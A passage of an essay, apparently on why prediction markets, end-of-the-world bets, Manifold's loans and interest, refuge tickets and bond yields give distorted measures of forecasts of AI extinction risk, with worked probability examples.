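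The superforecasters received a fixed sum for completing the survey, so they had no financial reason either to understate the risk or to estimate it accurately. In a later survey on combinations of events, the average estimate of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, mainly because two of the seven participants had roughly quadrupled their estimates. That change was larger than most of the events in the study would have caused. Many forecasters also initially gave answers that broke the rules of probability. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. This would test how well people know their own reasoning, but not whether their new estimates were right.

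It is unclear whether some warnings should raise or lower the estimate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that the experts thought extinction much more likely after AI had shut people out of voting or banking, since such a shock might make governments take the danger seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect that harm to provoke a strong reaction. In another of its studies, a similar group said that warnings with many deaths would lower their estimate of doom. Most of a disagreement may also remain after a question is answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a gap of about 20 percentage points between sceptics and people worried about AI. The answer to one of the best short-term questions would be expected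 to narrow that gap by about one point.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured how informative events were from market prices instead of people's own predictions. They had eight language models propose informative events for 293 Polymarket questions, then compared the average price in the 24 hours before and after each event resolved. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. The researchers could see how the price moved after the actual outcome of an event, but not how it would have moved after a different outcome, so they had to average over many questions. Because the questions had resolved, they could also check that Polymarket's prices were fairly accurate. Neither step is possible for extinction, a single question whose price nobody can check.

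Metaculus and Manifold both published versions of the most informative questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has four events, each with a conditional pair on extinction. Manifold's market for the conditional forecasts, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause…*, had just two traders, and its prices contradict each other. Traders put the risk at 45% if developers shut down an AI for seeking power and 13% if they don't, so the overall risk must be between 13% and 45%. They also put it at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk must be between 5% and 13%. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* had eight traders and gave the shutdown a 66% chance. At that probability, the first pair of prices implies an overall risk of 34%, well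 above the 13% maximum implied by the second pair.

### Death tolls

The top-rated event in *Conditional Trees* can be counted as having happened only if AI kills more than a million people and a panel of experts survives to judge the response. The panel's verdict may add little, since 34 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. Forecasters can also be asked about the number of deaths alone, and most of them would survive a disaster of that size.

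Yudkowsky objected to this approach in a comment on the Manifold market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans…*, which concerned deaths within three months and stood at 5% with seven traders. He wrote that most cases in which AI kills that many people are "cases where AI kills everyone", so the market covers only the unlikely case in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold can still pay out. He thought the most likely way for that to happen was somebody using a weaker AI to build a pandemic, and he wasn't sure that would count.

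If he is right, the price is misleading as well as incomplete, because it can fall as the risk of extinction rises. Suppose a trader gives a 10% chance that AI kills more than 5% of humanity, and thinks nine in ten of those catastrophes would kill everyone. There is then a 1% chance that a YES share pays out and a 90% chance that a NO share does, so the trader should pay at most 1.1 cents for YES. If the trader instead thinks only one in ten of those catastrophes would kill everyone, the chance that YES pays out is 9%, and a share is worth 9.1 cents. The trader's estimate of extinction risk is nine times higher in the first case, but the price is about eight times lower.

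Someone asked Yudkowsky in reply why AI should kill either nobody or everybody, with little in between. One possible reason is that an AI able to defeat human resistance at all could probably defeat all of it, but accidents and misuse can happen on any scale. Scrooge McDuck disputed the all-or-nothing view in *The curve of AI death*. Plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, so they become rarer by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the death toll. The post argued that thought experiments about AI are too weak to justify abandoning this pattern, and offered Manifold markets on different death tolls so that traders could estimate the curve.

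With such a curve, forecasts about small disasters can be used to estimate the chance of large ones. Suppose markets put the chance of an AI disaster with over 1,000 deaths at 20% and one with over a million at 4%. Each thousandfold increase in deaths divides the chance by five, so the estimate is 0.8% for a billion deaths and about 0.5% for eight billion. But small errors in the forecasts grow as the curve is extended. If the chance of a million deaths were 8% instead of 4%, the estimate for eight billion would rise to 2.4%, nearly five times as high. The Manifold markets that gave 10,000 deaths a slightly higher chance than 1,000 would produce a curve on which larger disasters are more likely than smaller ones.

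Survivors can check the part of the curve that covers small disasters, which would be real progress, but not whether the pattern continues up to disasters that kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Scrooge McDuck disagree about whether it does.

Deciding which deaths count is another difficulty. Scrooge McDuck had not settled whether to count deaths from a pandemic that started in a laboratory using AI to design a pathogen. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Its eight traders put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 78%.

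### Near misses

Some existential disasters would leave survivors or take years to finish, so markets might still pay out. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong argued that their prices would still be unreliable, because people who overestimate an existential risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. He suggested betting instead on near misses, such as large meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological technology. These events recur and people survive them, so people who underestimate how likely they are would lose money too.

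To estimate the chance of extinction from near misses, a forecaster still has to know how many near misses there are for each hit. For meteors, geometry gives a rough ratio. The distance to the Moon is about 60 times the Earth's radius, so if meteors pass at random and we ignore gravity, about one in 3,600 of those that come closer than the Moon will hit the Earth. Nobody has a similar ratio for AI. People may also become more careful after a near miss with AI, whereas they can do little about meteors.

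### Judges in 2100

Another approach lets people in the future decide what the right forecast would have been. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe…* will resolve by a poll asking philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and, if any exist, superintelligences what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. With 17 traders, the market stood at 38%. A pessimist can win this bet even if humanity survives, because the respondents may conclude that survival was lucky.

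One commenter expected the hindsight bias to be "enormous", since people tend to see whatever happened as having been likely. But even perfectly rational judges would, on average, estimate the risk too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, with a 50% risk of extinction, or easy to control, with a 2% risk. The right estimate today is 26%. Humanity survives in half of the hard cases and 98% of the easy ones, so among survivors the chance that AI was hard to control is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.98), or 34%. The judges' average estimate is therefore 18%, whether they have learned which case they were in or know only that humanity survived. Traders trying to predict the judges' estimate would also say 18%.

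Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign…* attempts to correct for this. A panel in 2100 will describe the chance of survival with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and an average of *α*/(*α* + *β*). Observing one survival adds 1 to *α*, so the question's rules subtract 1. If the right distribution today has *α* = 3 and *β* = 1, the risk of extinction is 25%. A panel that learned only that humanity survived would have *α* = 4 and a risk of 20%, and subtracting 1 from *α* restores the 25%.

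The correction works less well the more the panel knows. Judges with a century of evidence might give *α* = 400 and *β* = 100, and subtracting 1 from 400 changes almost nothing. Yet all their evidence comes from a world that survived, so the bias in the previous example remains. The question attracted three traders. Both markets also pay out only in 2100, so the lock-up cost leaves traders little to gain by correcting a badly wrong price.

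### Bets on protective laws

In August 2026, Simon Lermen proposed on LessWrong that AI pessimists bet on policies instead of disasters. They could buy YES on a US moratorium on new data centres, a federal AI safety law or an agreement between the United States and China. They would win money if the policy were adopted, in a world where they expect to live longer, and otherwise lose money that they didn't expect to have much time to use. Anyone with a different view of the policy's chances could take the other side, even if they agreed with the pessimists about extinction.

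Suppose a pessimist thinks a law has a 20% chance of passing, and expects to survive with probability 90% if it passes and 40% if it doesn't. If money is useful only to survivors, the most they should pay for a YES share is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36 cents.

Lermen regards the extra 16 cents as the pessimist's edge. Someone pointed out in reply that this amount would also distort the market's forecast of the law. A price of 36 cents could come from pessimists who think the law has a 20% chance, or from people who don't fear AI and think the law has a 36% chance. Anyone estimating the risk of doom from the price would need a separate, undistorted forecast of the law.

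Another commenter doubted that pessimists could tell which side to take. Money for reducing the risk may be most useful if policy has only partly succeeded and more work remains. It would be less useful if excellent laws had already solved the problem, or if nothing was close to passing and doom was nearly certain. Lermen had been thinking mainly of money to spend on oneself, for which the argument is simpler. A third reply noted that even this money might matter little if a safe superintelligence made almost everything cheap. A practical objection was that $100 staked on a moratorium is $100 a pessimist can't spend campaigning for one, and that the bet gives whoever takes the other side a reason to campaign against it.

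## Prepaid bets, loans and interest

Another approach is to give bettors money before the end date, which could address two separate problems. A winning bet on extinction pays out when nobody can use the money, and any long bet ties up a stake for years. Prepaid bets give pessimists money they can spend before the end. Platform loans and interest reduce the cost of tying up a stake, but they don't make a YES share on extinction worth any more to its holder.

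### Three bets on the end of the world

In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface on that date, even if AI controls everything else.

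Vasco Grilo (2024) announced a much larger bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Greg Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Colbourn later made a smaller bet with Caplan on Yudkowsky's terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) called it a much better deal for himself than the original.

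The pessimist repays twice the original sum in all three bets, so a bet lasting *T* years has a yearly real interest rate of 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if the world survives | Length | Real rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 3.67 years | 21% |
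| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | under 4 years | at least 19% |

### Why the odds do not reveal a probability

Someone who receives €10,000 and owes €20,000 only if humanity survives seems to break even when extinction is 50% likely. But a person who accepts such a bet may not think extinction is more likely than that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

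Suppose Colbourn could borrow €10,000 from a bank at a real rate of 10%. After 3.67 years he would owe about €14,200, compared with €20,000 under the bet. If *p* is the chance of doom, the expected repayments are (1 − *p*) × €14,200 and (1 − *p*) × €20,000, so the bet costs 41% more whether *p* is 1% or 90%. Whatever the chance of doom, the bet is better for the borrower than a loan only if its repayment is smaller.

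The same is true for the optimist. Grilo's money would otherwise have stayed in shares, which he expected to grow by 5% a year, or 20% over the period. He calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the promised transfer, and he expected 90%. Extinction would make his shares as useless to him as the transfer, so when he compares his estimate with the 60% threshold, the only risk he needs to count is that Colbourn survives and doesn't pay. Caplan similarly described his first bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

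Andrews and Farboodi give a general version of this result in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices doesn't depend on the chance that money will be worthless by then. The odds on prepaid bets would therefore not become a forecast if more people made them. As one of Grilo's readers observed, competition would push the repayment towards what a borrower owes on an ordinary personal loan.

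A pessimist's choice between money now and money later depends on both their beliefs and their use for the money. Colbourn thought that a sum given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. Someone with that view should take the bet even if they think extinction is impossible. Colbourn also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived, which would cover the repayment.

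A bet that depends on someone building a misaligned superintelligence can reveal a little more. A commenter on Caplan's post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 if somebody creates one and the world is not destroyed. An ordinary loan is not a substitute, because it would fall due even if nobody built a superintelligence. Ignoring the long wait, Yudkowsky's side of the bet makes financial sense only if the chance that somebody creates a misaligned superintelligence and the world survives is below 1%. That chance could be low because survival is unlikely or because nobody will build such a system.

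### Spending the money and paying it back

The pessimist gains from a prepaid bet only by spending the money before extinction. An optimist might therefore ask for security, but tying up the pessimist's money removes that gain. Suppose a pessimist with €20,000 locks it all away to guarantee the repayment and receives €10,000 for PauseAI. They could instead donate €10,000 of their own and keep the other €10,000 available to spend. Colbourn replied that he planned to hold about half his money for the long term anyway, because he put the chance of surviving the next five years at about 50%. But donating from his own savings would still leave him better off if humanity survived.

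Without collateral, the optimist has to trust a pessimist who may see little reason to save. Colbourn wrote that only an "immoral sociopath" would ignore the social consequences of breaking the agreement, and that he valued his reputation more than the sums at stake. One reader objected that a pessimist facing near-certain doom might do best to spend everything on preventing it, and accept a ruined reputation in the unlikely event of survival. Colbourn replied that this kind of short-term thinking had created the danger. He had considered offering his house as collateral but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Somebody on LessWrong suggested letting the pessimist pay a year after the deadline, which would allow them to spend everything first and then earn the money back, but the optimist would still be relying on the pessimist's future income.

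Several readers told Colbourn to take out a loan instead. He said he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and he could lose his collateral. Even at 15%, he would owe only about €16,700 after 3.67 years, so these risks explain only part of his choice.

He mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger and persuade others to do the same, so he would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the risk altogether to one from the effective altruism community. But as other readers objected, when people accept financially bad bets for publicity, bets become a worse guide to what anyone believes. Yudkowsky had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic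 stance".

### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He argued that pessimists would obviously do this if they took their view seriously.

For most pessimists, though, the incentive is smaller than this suggests. Someone who thinks doom is 20% likely within ten years expects a yearly risk of about 2.2%. A 7% loan has an expected cost of about 4.6% a year once they account for the chance of never repaying it. That is a reason to borrow more, but they still have an 80% chance of living with the debt. The criticism is stronger against someone who thinks doom is 50% likely within five years, because even a 10% loan has an expected cost of about −4% a year for them.

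Colbourn is a partial counterexample, since he offered bets of up to $250,000 and was willing to sell a rental house to pay them off. Other pessimists may not be able to borrow much, or may not want a few years of luxury. Many people feared nuclear war without running up huge debts, and few would say this proved them insincere.

### How Manifold returns a stake early

Manifold introduced loans mainly to make long-term questions more attractive. In the version that ran until January 2026, traders could collect a daily interest-free loan of 1% of their remaining stake. Collecting it every day returned half the stake after 69 days and 97% after a year. Manifold deducted the loans when the question resolved. According to comments on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026), the daily rate was once 4% and later 1.5%.

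Martin Randall pointed out on LessWrong that these loans also help people who expect doom. Someone who knows the world will end before 2030 can bet on questions that close later, collect the loans and never repay them. But this works for either side of any question, so it gives nobody a reason to buy YES on extinction.

Suppose Manifold immediately returned the whole stake as a loan, and YES cost 10 cents. If the world ended, buyers of YES and NO would both keep the loan and receive no payout they could use. If it survived, the YES buyer would owe 10 cents and the NO buyer would gain 10 cents. Someone who cares only about profit should therefore buy NO, however likely they think extinction is.

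The Manifold user brod argued in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* that interest would deal with the cost of locking up mana better than loans do. The post gives the example of a trader who bets 100 mana on a fair coin and receives either 200 mana or nothing after seven days. The trader values mana due tomorrow at 99% of mana today.

| Arrangement | Value of the bet today |
|---|---|
| No loans or interest | −6.8 mana |
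| 1% daily loans | −6.6 mana |
| 1% daily interest | −0.07 mana |

Without loans or interest, the expected payout of 100 mana is worth 100 × 0.99⁷ = 93.2 mana today. With loans, the trader collects 6.8 mana over the week but repays it on the seventh day, so they gain only from having it slightly early. Interest of 1 mana a day is worth 6.7 mana today, and the trader never repays it. If the trader valued tomorrow's mana at 1/1.01 of today's, interest would exactly offset the loss from locking up the stake. Loans could offset it only if Manifold returned the entire stake immediately.

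This example makes loans look less useful than they are on long questions. A trader with these preferences would value mana due in a year at less than 3% of the same amount today, and a week gives the loans little time to build up. For a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, loans would reduce the lock-up cost of a fair four-year bet of 100 mana from 17.7 mana to about 1.3, provided the trader didn't reach a borrowing limit.

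### Manifold's experiment with interest

In January 2026, Manifold replaced its daily loans with loans on demand at 0.03% a day, and began paying 5% annual interest on open positions. SG, one of its developers, said the aims were better accuracy, more activity and more fun. SG added the interest because the new loans, unlike the daily ones, did not favour long-term questions.

Traders disagreed about whether interest would favour long bets. One objected that it gives the same return on a single long bet as on a series of short ones. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) explained that interest makes up for the return on a safe investment, but not for the larger profits good traders could make on other questions. Loans free a trader's mana for those other bets. One active trader reported raising their minimum expected profit for a new bet from 1.8% to 4% after the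 free loans stopped.

Manifold soon brought back the daily loans and withdrew the interest. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) gives several reasons. Daily loans made interest less necessary, and users found interest less exciting than other things Manifold could do with the same amount of new mana. Users had also created fake markets to collect interest. A commenter had predicted this a few days earlier, announcing a plan to open a market called "resolves YES" and use it as a piggy bank. Paying interest in mana every day was open to abuse, and paying it in extra shares confused people.

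By April 2026, Manifold's FAQ listed free daily loans of 1% to 3% of a trader's positions, depending on their subscription. It listed no interest on positions. Total loans could not exceed a trader's equity, or three times their equity with the most expensive subscription. A trader who has reached this limit again has a reason to prefer questions that resolve soon. Loans were also available only on questions with more than ten traders, which would exclude several of the small markets on AI disasters.

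According to brod, Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money, pay interest. They have a stronger reason to do so than Manifold, because their customers could earn interest on the same dollars elsewhere. Mana can't be invested outside Manifold, although people who buy it with dollars give up the return they could have earned on those dollars.

### What interest does to an extinction price

Removing the lock-up cost makes it worthwhile to correct many long-term prices, but on an extinction question it can move the price further from what traders believe. The trader in the earlier example thinks extinction within four years is 20% likely and has an extinction weight of 0.1. Without interest, they would buy YES below 2.0 cents and NO when YES is above 19.7 cents. With interest that exactly covers their lock-up cost, both limits become 2.4 cents, so they have a reason to push the price down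 to that level even though they think extinction is 20% likely.

Interest paid in shares or at resolution would be worthless to YES holders after extinction. Daily interest paid in mana would reach them before extinction, but NO holders would earn the same rate and also collect the payout if humanity survived.

### Refuge tickets

The economist Robin Hanson looked for an asset that would stay valuable until shortly before a disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, published on Overcoming Bias, he proposed selling tradable tickets for places in underground shelters on particular future dates. Ticket prices would rise when people thought a disaster was more likely, which would reward correct pessimists while they could still spend the money or use the shelter.

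Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and general wealth. To correct for this, Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, suggested giving each refuge a nearby resort, equally basic but without the protection. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would measure the risk. Traders could also buy tickets valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, which would show whether they expected the policy to make disaster more likely. Hanson estimated that a $2 million refuge could support 36 people for four years.

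He recognised that ticket holders might not reach the shelter in time and that its managers might turn them away. But the main weakness for forecasting AI extinction is that a ticket is valuable only if the shelter saves people, and an AI that kills everyone also kills the people in the shelter. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 20% likely, but that shelters would help in only 1% of such catastrophes, should value the protection no more than someone who expects a 0.2% chance of a disaster that shelters always survive. Ticket prices would therefore mostly reflect the risk of disasters that leave survivors.

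### Interest rates as a measure of doom

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates across the economy might show how likely people think doom is. People would save less if they expected to die soon or if they expected AI to make them much richer, and borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Real interest rates were low, so the three concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

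In a simple version of the standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × expected growth − an allowance for uncertainty,

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. If *γ* is 2, a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as a rise of half a point in expected growth. A high interest rate could therefore mean fear or optimism, and greater uncertainty about the future could hide either.

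Informed investors may also have little influence on interest rates. The EA Forum reply to Chow and colleagues compared the rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers, because those consumers' savings affect rates more than the views of a few experts do. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original argument, added that no financial analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Investors who expect rapid AI progress can buy shares in AI companies instead, and a commenter on the reply knew many who had. Those shares can rise even if AI later kills their owners, so their prices don't measure the risk of extinction either.

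Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. In the paper's simple model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. That outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters.

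The model may be missing something, because it would be odd if faster AI progress made investors less worried about extinction and less hopeful about growth. In another model, built by Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi suggest that in models like this, the gains could go mainly to owners of risky assets, leaving the people whose savings set bond prices with less to spend. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. This could be because investors think open models are more dangerous, or because they think open models will spread economic growth more widely.
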